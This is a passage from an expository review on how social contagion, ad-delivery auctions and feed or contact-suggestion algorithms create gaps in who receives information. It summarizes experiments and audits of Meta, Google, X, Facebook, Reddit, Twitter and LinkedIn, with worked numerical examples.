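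Beaman and Dillon's trial gives the clearest evidence of the three on access gaps. It gives little evidence on thresholds, because they measured how far people were from the nearest trained farmer, not how many trained farmers they knew.

### Peer leaders and HIV prevention

In Wilder and colleagues' trial, an algorithm chose young people as leaders to promote condom use and HIV testing among their friends. Social workers first asked only some of the young people about their contacts. The algorithm then picked leaders expected to inform as many people as possible under a range of assumptions about how easily information spreads. It assumed that half of those invited would attend, and it chose more leaders once attendance was known.

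Key risk behaviours fell significantly in the group where an algorithm chose the leaders, but not in the group where leaders were chosen for their popularity or the group that was only observed. Wilder and colleagues conclude that choosing leaders by algorithm was substantially more effective than choosing them by popularity.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from information spreading. *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that some behaviours changed among the peer leaders but not in the population as a whole. The leaders were about a fifth of the young people and had eight weeks of regular contact with the research team. An average over all the young people therefore combines the effect of training the leaders with any effect on their friends.

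The algorithm assumed simple contagion and did not weight groups separately. The main results measure behaviour, so they do not show who heard the message or whether some groups heard it less. According to the preliminary report, fewer participants stayed in the study than in comparable research. If those who left had few contacts, the remaining sample would underrepresent the people most likely to miss the information.

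### Why ordinary data rarely settle the question

Platforms and surveys have far more data than these experiments, but usually without random assignment. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a study of QuitNet, a social media site for people giving up smoking. Its users were more likely to abstain if they had contact with several others who were abstaining. Reinforcement could explain this, but people already determined to quit may also seek out more contacts who have quit.

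Similar people can adopt the same product or behaviour without influencing each other. Van der Leij (2011), in *Experimenting with Buddies*, calls homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, one of the most pervasive features of social networks. Friends may therefore see the same advertisement, shop in the same places or face the same prices. A person with three friends who have adopted is then more likely to adopt than a person with one, even if nobody talks about it.

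A simple contagion can look like a complex one when researchers don't know which posts users saw. Suppose a user's friends post about a vacancy one after another, each post has a 20 percent chance of appearing in the user's feed, and everyone who sees a post applies. A researcher who knows only which friends have posted would conclude that 20 percent of users needed one friend to post before they applied, 16 percent needed two and 13 percent needed three, although all of them applied after seeing a single post. A complex contagion can also look simple when someone sees one post online and hears the same news from a colleague, because the researcher counts only the post.

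Online ties may also be a poor guide to who talks to whom. In pilot studies for the HIV trial, many young people on Facebook were not friends there with the people they knew at the drop-in centre, and others did not use Facebook.

Individual thresholds are hard to recover even from a complete record. Tanase and colleagues point out that if someone adopted after three friends had, two might have been enough. If someone never adopted, the data do not show whether they would have done so if more friends had. People also take time to act, so their thresholds look higher than they are if more friends adopt in the meantime.

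Averaging over many people doesn't solve the problem, because thresholds differ. Suppose 60 percent of people need one source, 24 percent need two, 10 percent need three and the rest need more. The shares who act after one, two and three sources are 60, 84 and 94 percent. A simple contagion with a 60 percent chance of transmission from each source gives the same figures. The distinction still matters for access gaps, because the people who need several sources may mostly belong to one group.

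### What a decisive experiment would randomize and record

An experiment that could distinguish simple from complex contagion would need to vary the number of sources separately from the number of messages. Participants could receive one message from one contact, three messages from the same contact, or one message from each of three contacts. The table gives the share of participants predicted to act under each theory, assuming that each message has a 20 percent chance of prompting action under simple contagion and that everyone needs three sources under complex contagion.

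| Messages received | Simple contagion | Threshold of three sources |
|---|---|---|
| One, from one contact | 20% | 0% |
| Three, from one contact | 49% | 0% |
| Three, from three contacts | 49% | 100% |

The most important comparison is between the last two rows, because the number of messages is the same in both. Real results would be less extreme, but any clear advantage for three contacts would show that separate sources matter. Researchers could repeat the test with the same people and different pieces of information to see who usually needs more than one source.

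The experiment should also randomize whether the sources belong to the recipient's group. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether people trust their own group more or hear from it more often.

The researchers would need to record each step separately. They would log which messages people opened and ask what they had heard elsewhere. They could test belief by paying participants to tell genuine vacancies from false ones, and accuracy by asking for the closing date. They would measure action by counting applications. A unique link for each person would show who passed the news on and to whom, much as the coded calendars did in Mali.

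Experiments on how gaps develop would need to compare whole communities, because one person's decision affects what others hear. Researchers could assign each community the same number of ties between groups but vary how the ties are arranged and whether they are designed to work in one direction or both. They could also vary where the seeds are and whether a recommender orders the messages or suggests new contacts. The main outcome would be each group's reach, measured at deadlines fixed in advance.

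Such an experiment would have to be large. If about half of people act, detecting a ten-point difference between two conditions takes roughly 800 people at the usual statistical standards. Detecting whether that difference is ten points larger in one group than in another of the same size takes about 3,100, twice as many as Centola recruited in 2010. Comparing communities would take even more, because people who influence each other are not independent observations.

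## Audits of ad delivery

Advertising gives outsiders an unusually direct way to test a platform's algorithm. Anyone can buy an ad, and the platform reports how many people saw it, where they were and often how many were women and men. Auditors use these reports to measure delivery skew, the difference between the people an ad reaches and the mix of people the advertiser aimed at. They usually start with a group's delivery ratio:

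delivery ratio = views by the group / all views.

If an advertiser targets equal numbers of women and men, but men account for 60 percent of the views, the men's delivery ratio is 0.60 instead of 0.50.

### How an auction can favour one group

Each time a user is about to see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. On Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the ads compete on their total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

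total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The bid is what the advertiser offers to pay for an action such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to take that action, and the quality score rates the ad's content. Most advertisers set only a budget and a goal, and the platform chooses a bid for each user. The platform does not report these bids or what it cost to reach each user.

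Suppose a job ad bids $5 for a click and has a quality score worth 2 cents. The platform predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click. The ad's total value is then 12 cents for a male user and 7 cents for a female user. If the best rival ad is always worth 10 cents, every man sees the job ad and no woman does. Rival ads vary in value in practice, so the skew is usually smaller, but a small difference in predicted response can decide which ad wins an auction.

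Price can have the same effect even when the predictions are identical. Suppose the platform expects 2 percent of both groups to click, but other advertisers compete harder for women, so the best rival ad is worth 10 cents for a man and 15 cents for a woman. The job ad again reaches only men, and it would have to bid more than $6.50 a click to reach women. If the platform sets bids to get the most clicks from a fixed budget, it has a reason to bid less where clicks are expensive, which can widen the gap further.

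Splitting the budget equally between men and women does not solve the problem. The table shows how many views $300 buys, assuming a thousand views cost $10 for men and $15 for women regardless of how the advertiser splits the money.

| Spending | Views by men | Views by women | Total views | Men's delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 on men | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 1.00 |
| $150 on each | 15,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 0.60 |
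| $120 on men, $180 on women | 12,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 0.50 |

Getting equal views from women and men requires spending 60 percent of the money on women. This split yields 4 percent fewer total views than equal spending and 20 percent fewer than buying only the cheapest views.

### Separating the platform from the market

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found that more men than women saw ads for careers in science and technology, even though the ads were meant to be gender-neutral. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, summarize their explanation, which is that advertisers competed more for women and so made them more expensive to reach.

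An audit of a single ad has trouble separating the effect of ad prices from the platform's predictions or from differences in who is online. *Discrimination through Optimization* (Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) introduced the paired-ad audit, in which the auditor runs two similar ads at the same time, with the same budget and the same balanced audience. Prices and online habits affect both ads, so a difference in who sees them points to the platform's treatment of the ads themselves. The audit found that Facebook delivered job and housing ads unevenly by race and gender even when the advertiser had targeted everyone equally. Ads about bodybuilding went to an audience more than 80 percent male.

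The usual measure is the difference between a group's delivery ratios for the two ads:

*D* = delivery ratio for the first ad − delivery ratio for the second ad.

This design misses part of the access gap. If women cost more to reach and both ads go to audiences that are 60 percent male as a result, *D* is zero even though fewer women than men saw each ad. A paired audit is good evidence of what the platform adds to the gap, but estimating how many women missed a vacancy also requires each ad's delivery ratio.

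### Ads for colleges

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired ads for for-profit colleges with ads for public ones. In the United States, 25 percent of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14 percent at public colleges, and for-profit colleges have a history of targeting racial minorities. An algorithm that learns from past behaviour could repeat that pattern even when a college aims its ads at everyone.

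The colleges in each pair offered online degrees and admitted at least about half of their applicants. One pair was Strayer University, where 79 percent of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7 percent are.

Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their location. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 White voters. They drew the Black voters from one set of media markets and the White voters from another, so a viewer's location indicated their race. To check that location did not explain the results, the researchers repeated each test with the places swapped.

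The researchers first ran plain ads that showed a campus or logo. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad had a larger share of Black viewers than the public college's ad, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The researchers then used ads that the colleges themselves had run, choosing one with a Black student for each for-profit college and one with a White student for each public college. In one comparison of Strayer and Colorado State, the gap in the share of Black viewers (*D*) rose from 0.07 to 0.11. A single increase like this could be partly due to chance, but the evidence of skew was stronger with the realistic ads for all three pairs of colleges. Both the colleges' choice of pictures and the platform's response to them contributed to this additional skew.

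The researchers also tested three colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State's. Ads for the other two colleges skewed in the same direction, and the skew was significant for two of the three colleges.

Seeing more ads is not necessarily an advantage. Students at for-profit colleges have higher loan default rates and lower earnings than comparable students elsewhere, according to research that Imana and colleagues cite. The concern is that Black users see relatively more ads for these colleges. *D* alone doesn't show whether they saw more for-profit ads, fewer public ones, or both.

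The colleges also differ in other ways, such as how well known they are, so the audit cannot show which difference the platform responded to. American law does not always require proof of the cause. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a significant difference in outcomes can be enough to require the platform to justify it.

### How wrong guesses about race hide skew

Only a few American states publish voter records that include race. Elsewhere, auditors can estimate race from a person's surname and address, most often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) show in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* that mistakes in these estimates can hide a real skew.

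The researchers measured the method's error rates on North Carolina voters, accepting a label when its estimated probability was above 50 percent. They then calculated how those errors would affect an auditor who used the labels to build an audience of 30,000 that was meant to be balanced. The counts are rounded.

| List | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 people labelled Black | 7,466 | 7,090 | 444 |
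| 15,000 people labelled White | 2,156 | 12,369 | 476 |

In one example, the platform shows the first ad to 5.7 percent of the Black people in the audience and 7.3 percent of everyone else. It shows the second ad to 6.5 percent of all groups. If the auditor knew everyone's race and targeted 15,000 people from each group, the first ad would reach 848 Black and 1,102 White people, and the second would reach 975 of each. The Black share would be 43 percent for the first ad and 50 percent for the second, a difference of 0.07. The test statistic would be 4.07, far above the 1.64 required for significance.

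With the inferred labels, the first ad reaches 976 people from the list labelled Black and 1,065 from the list labelled White. The apparent Black share is 48 percent, so the measured difference is only 0.02. The test statistic falls to 1.39, and an auditor would report no significant skew. The measured difference shrinks because nearly half the people on the "Black" list are White, and the platform shows them the ad at the higher rate. Random gender labels can shrink a measured gap among physicists in the same way.

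Imana and colleagues proved that if the platform treats racial groups alike, both ads reach the same mix of people and the expected difference is zero, however inaccurate the auditor's race labels are. If there is a skew, errors in the labels make it look smaller. The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's actual race, or to behaviour closely related to it, and not to the auditor's labels.

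An auditor who knows the error rates can partly correct for the errors. The numbers of viewers from the two lists give two equations, which the auditor can solve for the general delivery rate and the strength of the skew. In the example, the corrected difference is 0.06 and the test statistic is 3.73. The researchers tested this correction only in simulations, and it treats the error rates as exactly known, so a real result would be less certain than the test statistic suggests.

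Raising the probability required to accept a label from 50 to 70 percent also lowers the share of White people on the "Black" list from 47 to 38 percent. But it removes people whose names are less strongly associated with their race, so the audit covers a narrower group.

### Public services and people without labels

Skewed delivery can undermine a campaign meant to reduce a gap. Corpus and Koenecke cite research finding that ads for a food-benefit programme in California consistently reached too few Spanish speakers. People who see such an ad may tell others, so if Spanish speakers mostly hear news from each other, the shortfall could continue by word of mouth.

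One study examined Google Search ads that a US state agency ran to promote advice and grants for small businesses. Women were underrepresented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted women and men to see the ads equally often. It ran two campaigns with the same settings, but asked Google to maximize clicks on the ad in one and conversions in the other. A conversion was a second click, on a useful link within the website.

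From April to November 2024, men accounted for 55.0% of views in the clicks campaign and 48.6% in the conversions campaign. Men clicked on the ad more often, while women who saw it were slightly more likely to make the second click. The campaigns' goals alone could therefore have pushed delivery toward men in the first and toward women in the second, but the researchers could not confirm this from outside Google.

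They tried to correct the skew with budget splitting, which replaces one campaign with several, each with its own budget and aimed at one group. Google labels each user male, female or unknown, and it doesn't let advertisers target the unknown group separately. The agency could exclude these users or add them to the male or female group. Excluding them would have denied the information to people who may be especially likely to have low incomes or to be non-binary.

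For six weeks in January and February 2025, the agency ran two campaigns at a time, one for women and one for men, and alternated which one also included users of unknown gender. It allocated half the budget to each gender. The table shows the male share of views, excluding users of unknown gender.

| Campaign goal | No gender targeting | One gender plus unknown users | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
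| Clicks | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Conversions | 0.486 | 0.494 | 0.526 |

In the clicks campaign, including unknown users made almost no difference. The 99 percent confidence interval for 0.547 runs from 0.533 to 0.561, which includes the original 0.550. Excluding unknown users clearly reduced the skew but did not remove it. The original campaign would have reached about 400 more women at the share achieved by including unknown users, and more than 4,000 more at the share achieved by excluding them.

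The original conversions campaign slightly favoured women. When the ads were targeted at one gender at a time, the campaign favoured men by a larger margin. Including unknown users gave a share of 0.494, the closest to the goal of 0.50, but this was again too close to the original figure to show a clear effect. The split campaigns also ran in different months from the original ones, so seasonal changes could account for some of the differences.

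The overshoot is expected, given the price example. In the clicks campaign that targeted one gender at a time, men accounted for 49.9 percent of spending but 52.2 percent of views, so a view by a woman cost about 10 percent more than a view by a man. Equal views would have required spending about 52 percent of the money on women. That share changes with prices, so an advertiser has to keep adjusting it.

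Corpus and Koenecke found that a thousand views cost least when ads had no gender targeting, more when they targeted one gender plus users of unknown gender, and most when they targeted one gender only. They recommend the middle option as a compromise between cost and skew. The saving is clearer than the reduction in skew, because the male share of views changed little.

These figures are also limited because some viewers' gender is unknown. If 30 percent of views come from people without a gender label, and the male share among the rest is 0.547, the true male share could be anywhere from 0.38 (if all the unlabelled viewers are women) to 0.68 (if they are all men). The researchers simulated several mixtures more plausible than these extremes and mostly found less skew with the split budget than with the original campaign. When they assumed that the unlabelled viewers were mostly men, as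 one estimate of Google's audience suggests, the skew towards men increased.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

American platforms do not let advertisers target housing, job or credit ads by gender or race, so an advertiser cannot split a job ad's budget between those groups, and any correction has to come from the platform. Meta built one after the federal government sued it in June 2022, alleging that its delivery of housing ads was discriminatory. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to develop what became the Variance Reduction System.

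On January 9, 2023, the Justice Department announced that Meta had built the system and that both sides had agreed on targets for it. Meta began using it for housing ads that month and for job and credit ads later in the year, so Corpus and Koenecke's date of 2024 is too late. Meta also planned to extend it to insurance and other financial products from early 2025. The settlement placed the housing system under court oversight until June 27, 2026.

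The system compares each group's delivery ratio with its eligible ratio, which is the group's share of all ad views, from any advertiser, among the people the ad was aimed at over the previous 30 days. The gap between them is

variance = ½ × (sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|).

Variance here means roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for delivery to match the eligible audience, not variance in the statistical sense. If the eligible ratio is 0.50 for each gender and the delivery ratios are 0.40 for men and 0.60 for women, the variance is 0.10.

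When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users, which changes the ad's chances of winning each auction. It takes gender from what users report and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The system that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of the user's behaviour and the latest variance measurement, but not an individual's race or gender.

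The settlement required a variance of no more than 10 percent by gender in 91.7 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and by estimated race in 81 percent of them. Guidehouse, an outside reviewer paid by Meta, checks Meta's calculations using summary data that Meta supplies. It runs no test ads of its own.

Three features of these rules weaken the link between low variance and equal access. One is that the eligible ratio gives more weight to people who see more ads. Suppose an audience has 100 men who each see 300 ads a month and 100 women who each see 200. The eligible ratio is 60 to 40, and the system would treat an ad with 60 percent of its views from men as perfectly balanced.

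The rules also measure variance by the number of views rather than the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. The ad's variance can be zero even though only one woman has received the information. Where people need to hear from several sources, the repeated views would be even less useful because they all come from one advertiser.

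The settlement's targets treat small and large ads alike, so Meta could meet the target for race while leaving out the largest 19 percent of ads. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19 percent had almost 79 percent of the views. There is no evidence that Meta leaves out the largest ads.

### What the system does to reach and cost

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They used ads for products and services other than housing, because Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label. They ran 36 pairs of ads, half to measure race and half to measure gender. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for a day.

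Without the system, variance by race exceeded 10 percent in all 18 pairs. With it, variance was below 10 percent in every pair and below 5 percent in 15. Variance by gender was already within 5 percent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it as the average delivery ratio of the ads with the system on. This may overstate the system's accuracy, because it compares those ads with their own average. The system still changed delivery. An ad for a hair product went to an audience that was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system and 43 to 44 percent Black with it.

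The system appeared to have much less effect on job and credit ads, where Meta uses it voluntarily and has no legal target. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, the audience was still 55 to 60 percent Black. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that job ads do not get the full correction that housing ads get.

On average, ads with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people, and the cost per person reached was 12 percent higher. In four of the six tests of the hair ad, fewer people from both groups saw it with the system on. This is known as levelling down, where the gap shrinks without benefiting the group that was behind. The two versions of each ad ran in separate audiences to keep them from competing with each other, and differences between those audiences add some uncertainty to the averages.

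As an alternative, the researchers split $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in each group examined than the system did for the same total budget. The researchers conclude that the loss of reach comes from how Meta built the system, and that balanced delivery does not have to reduce reach.

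Corpus and Koenecke found that budget splitting raises costs, but they compared it with a campaign that made no correction. Splitting can cost more than doing nothing and still cost less than Meta's system. Meta could split budgets for advertisers using its existing estimates of race and gender, though it would still have to adjust the shares when one group costs more to reach. Errors in those estimates would remain a problem under either method, because balancing the estimated groups does not guarantee balance between the actual ones.

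### When groups respond at different rates

*Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection to any method of equalizing views. If one group responds to an ad more often than another, equal delivery produces fewer responses for the same money, even if the platform's predictions are perfectly accurate.

Suppose an ad costs $10 per thousand views, whether men or women see it, and 2 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women who see it click on it. Spending $300 to show it only to men brings 600 clicks. Dividing the same number of views equally brings 300 clicks from men and 150 from women, a quarter fewer in total. Many advertisers would not willingly accept fewer clicks, and if a platform imposed an equal division, some might advertise less, which would reduce access for everyone.

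The objection is strongest when clicks are a good measure of what the advertiser wants. A campaign about food benefits has a different purpose, and Spanish speakers might ignore an ad simply because it is in English. Their low response would then be a reason to translate the ad rather than to show it to fewer of them. In the small-business campaign, men were more likely to click on the ad, but women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website, so a rule that favours the more responsive group could favour either, depending on which response is counted.

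Whether to correct skewed ad delivery and who pays for the correction are separate choices. Baumann and colleagues' simulations suggest that fairness rules tend to even out delivery by reducing it for the better-served group, unless the platform explicitly shares the cost. When Imana and colleagues tested Meta's correction, advertisers paid more for each person reached, and fewer people saw the ads. They propose requiring that an ad get at least as many views with the correction as without it, or changing how the auction sets prices so that Meta pays part of the extra cost.

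## Experiments and audits on social media feeds and contact suggestions

Advertisers receive a report on who saw their ad, but outsiders get no such report for an ordinary post. To study how ranking affects a feed, researchers pay users to change a setting, record what loads in users' browsers, set up test accounts, or work with the platform. Most of these studies measure how ranking changes the average feed, but few compare what different groups of readers receive.

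### News in X's two feeds

X's "Following" feed shows posts from accounts the user follows in chronological order, while its "For You" feed ranks posts and also includes some from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About 85 percent of them said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

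Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts by news organizations made up 26.7 percent of the chronological feeds and 11.3 percent of the ranked ones. Comparing each person's two feeds, the researchers estimated the difference at 15.5 percentage points, a fall of 58 percent. Political activists' share was higher in the ranked feeds, at 27.3 percent compared with 21.5 percent, as was entertainment accounts' share, at 51.6 percent compared with 42.4 percent.

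Participants who switched to the ranked feed used X more, so they could have seen as much news as before even if it made up a smaller share of their posts. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured both the number and the share of posts with news links. In late 2023, 243 American users spent a week on the ranked feed and a week on the chronological feed, in random order, while researchers recorded every post that loaded in their browsers. In the ranked week, participants loaded about 709 more posts but about 30 fewer with links to news sites. Posts with news links made up 0.94 percent of the ranked feed, compared with 3.26 percent of the chronological feed.

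These percentages are much lower than those of Gauthier and colleagues because Wang, Huang and colleagues counted links to a list of rated news sites, while Gauthier's team counted everything that news organizations' accounts posted. Wang, Huang and colleagues also included posts that people saw elsewhere on X, such as on profile pages. In the week before the experiment, two-thirds of the posts that participants saw came from outside both feeds, so a story missing from someone's feed could still reach them through another part of the site.

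The audit gives little evidence that ranking made the news more accurate, despite the title's claim of higher quality. It scored each linked site with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that assesses the political slant and reliability of news sources. Sites in the ranked feed were less extreme and less in line with the reader's own politics, but a site's slant doesn't determine whether its news is accurate. The abstract also calls these sites slightly more reliable, although the difference was not statistically significant.

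### What lasts after the ranking stops

Ranking can also change which accounts people follow. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. Switching did not significantly change whether they followed news outlets.

When a user follows a new account, its posts also appear in the user's chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues therefore compared the chronological feeds that both groups of users would have seen after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed.

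The researchers conclude that users keep following these accounts after they turn the algorithm off. The evidence is indirect because it comes from different people, who had used the ranked feed before the experiment and then switched to the chronological one. After seven weeks, they followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who had stayed on the ranked feed. The researchers did not observe anyone switching the algorithm on and then off again. The conclusion is still plausible, since unfollowing an account takes a deliberate step.

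The loss of news seems easier to reverse. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets. This result comes from only 599 participants, but it makes sense if they already followed those outlets and the ranking had placed the posts too low for them to see.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting users chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that political content, about 13.5 percent of Facebook feeds, increased by 15.2 percent in the chronological feed, and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8 percent. The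 second increase would bring untrustworthy content from the reported average of 2.6 percent to about 4.4 percent.

Ranking therefore seems to have protected the average Facebook user from some unreliable content. On Instagram, the chronological feed raised untrustworthy content by 22.1 percent, but Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* describes this increase as not statistically significant. It also reports that the type of feed did not significantly affect what users on either platform knew about the election or the news. People may have learned the same facts from television, websites or friends.

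A related test removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, this reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent but also lowered participants' knowledge of the news. Reshares had apparently carried useful news along with unreliable material.

Few users may have feeds that match these averages. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) examined data on all active American adults on the two platforms and found that exposure to untrustworthy sources was highly concentrated. An average of 2.6 percent could mean that untrustworthy sources make up 2.6 percent of every feed, or that they make up 52 percent of the feed for one user in 20 and none of it for everyone else. In the second case, an algorithm that halves the average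 might greatly reduce exposure for a few people without affecting most users.

### Who loses, and how late the news arrives

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared how ranking affected different readers, though they measured values rather than information. In September and October 2024, they collected both feeds from 715 American users of X. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and the researchers compared these with the values users said they held.

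Users mostly followed accounts whose posts reflected their own values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking favoured correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study also found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the difference. X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. The algorithm may have treated these replies as a sign of interest and shown Democrats more such posts. The evidence is thin because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies were only 6.8 percent of all engagement.

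A feed that conflicts with someone's values may be just as informative as one that doesn't, and may include things that the accounts they follow leave out, but it isn't always what they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter, found that users only slightly preferred the posts in their ranked timeline to those in a chronological one, and that they were less likely to prefer the political posts the algorithm had selected.

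| Study | Platform and year of data | Effect of ranking on the content of feeds | Comparison of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Far fewer posts from news outlets | By party |
| Wang, Huang and colleagues | X, 2023 | Fewer news links, no clear change in reliability | By political leaning |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Less political and untrustworthy content on Facebook | Headline results are averages |
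| Epstein and colleagues | X, 2024 | More posts that conflict with readers' values | By party |

The main results of the four studies don't show whether the effect of ranking differs by education, income, language or interest in news, or how old posts were when people saw them. The studies establish that ranking changes the average feed, but not who loses access to timely or accurate information.

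Two findings come close to showing an access gap. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that conservative participants saw less reliable news sites than liberal participants did, whichever feed they used, but did not report whether ranking made this gap larger or smaller. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the 24 percent of participants who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand were more likely to have a college education than those on the ranked feed (63 percent compared with 56 percent).

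These figures imply that about 26 percent of college-educated participants and about 21 percent of the others had been using the chronological feed. If each type of feed showed both groups the same share of news, news would make up 15.3 percent of the average college-educated user's feed and 14.5 percent of the average feed for everyone else. This gap of less than one percentage point is small, but the calculation assumes that ranking removes news equally from both groups' feeds, which the experiment was too small to test reliably.

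The best figures on the age of posts come from Reddit. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts, every two minutes for 11 months. In a sample of 10,000 posts, the median age while on the list was about nine hours. Posts stayed in the top 100 for 6.1 hours on average, so someone who looked at the list once a day would see only about a quarter of them.

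Recent activity kept posts on the r/popular list. A post with twice as many comments as another had 92 percent higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, while a post twice as old had 39 percent lower odds. Everyone sees the same list, so the ranking cannot favour one group directly, but it can still favour people who check often. The researchers could see how old posts were while on the list, but not when any particular person read them.

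### Contact suggestions on Twitter

*The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compares how Twitter accounts gained followers before and after the site introduced its "Who to Follow" suggestions in 2010. Accounts at every level of popularity benefited, but the most popular benefited substantially more than average. *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (2017) summarizes the result the same way.

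According to Ferrara and colleagues, part of the explanation is that Twitter suggested accounts roughly in proportion to how many followers they already had. An account with 10,000 followers would be suggested about ten times as often as one with 1,000. Popular accounts had a smaller advantage before, without suggestions, when the larger account would have gained less than ten times as many new followers as the smaller one. Su and colleagues also found that users were more likely to accept suggestions of popular accounts.

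This is good evidence that real suggestions increase inequality in creator visibility, as many simulated recommenders do. The effect on readers is less clear. Following the same popular accounts could narrow some access gaps, but local or specialist news from small accounts may reach fewer people.

A later audit, *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), compared test accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions with test accounts that chose whom to follow through social endorsement. The first group followed users who were more popular and more likely to follow each other. These connections among the followed users could help complex contagion, but the audit did not track any information through the networks.

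Platforms can also make suggestions more varied. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) describes an experiment in which Twitter changed which accounts it suggested to new users. Among users who accepted all 20 suggestions, the change clearly affected how similar their contacts were to each other, but these users were not typical. The study measured whether such users stayed on Twitter, not what they learned from it.

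### Suggestions and jobs on LinkedIn

LinkedIn's experiments bear more directly on access because they include an outcome that matters to the receiver. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) analysed tests of the site's "People You May Know" suggestions on more than 20 million people over five years. Different versions of the algorithm led users to add more or fewer weak ties, meaning contacts with whom they shared few connections or rarely interacted.

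Weak ties generally helped people move to new jobs more than strong ties did. Moderately weak ties led to the most job moves when tie strength was measured by the number of shared contacts, but the weakest ties helped most when it was measured by how often two people interacted. Weak ties helped more than strong ones in highly digital industries, while strong ties helped more in less digital ones.

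A contact who shares a few connections with someone may be distant enough to know about different jobs, yet close enough for others to vouch for them. That would fit a mixture of simple and complex contagion, but the experiments cannot separate the two because they recorded job moves, not how many people had told someone about a vacancy. The main results also don't show whether the suggestions widened or narrowed gaps between groups of job seekers.

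To find tests that increase inequality, LinkedIn also uses the Atkinson index, which gives extra weight to people who have little. *Fairness through Experimentation* explains how the company calculates the index for the users in each version of a test, using a measure such as the number of job notifications each person receives. The company applied it to thousands of experiments over more than a year.

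Suppose that in the old version, half of users hear about four vacancies a month and half hear about nine. In the new version, the figures are three and 12. The average rises from 6.5 to 7.5, so an ordinary test would count the new version as an improvement. But the Atkinson index (with ε set to 1) rises from 0.08 to 0.20, so the company can see that the gain may be going to people who already had the most. Someone then has to find out who these people are, because the index doesn't identify them.

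### Posts that the algorithm left out

A record of someone's feed doesn't show which other posts the algorithm could have included. Suppose two people each see two job vacancies in a week, but the platform had four suitable vacancies for the first person and 40 for the second. Ranking hid half of the suitable vacancies from the first person and 95 percent from the second, but an outsider who sees only the feeds would find no difference.

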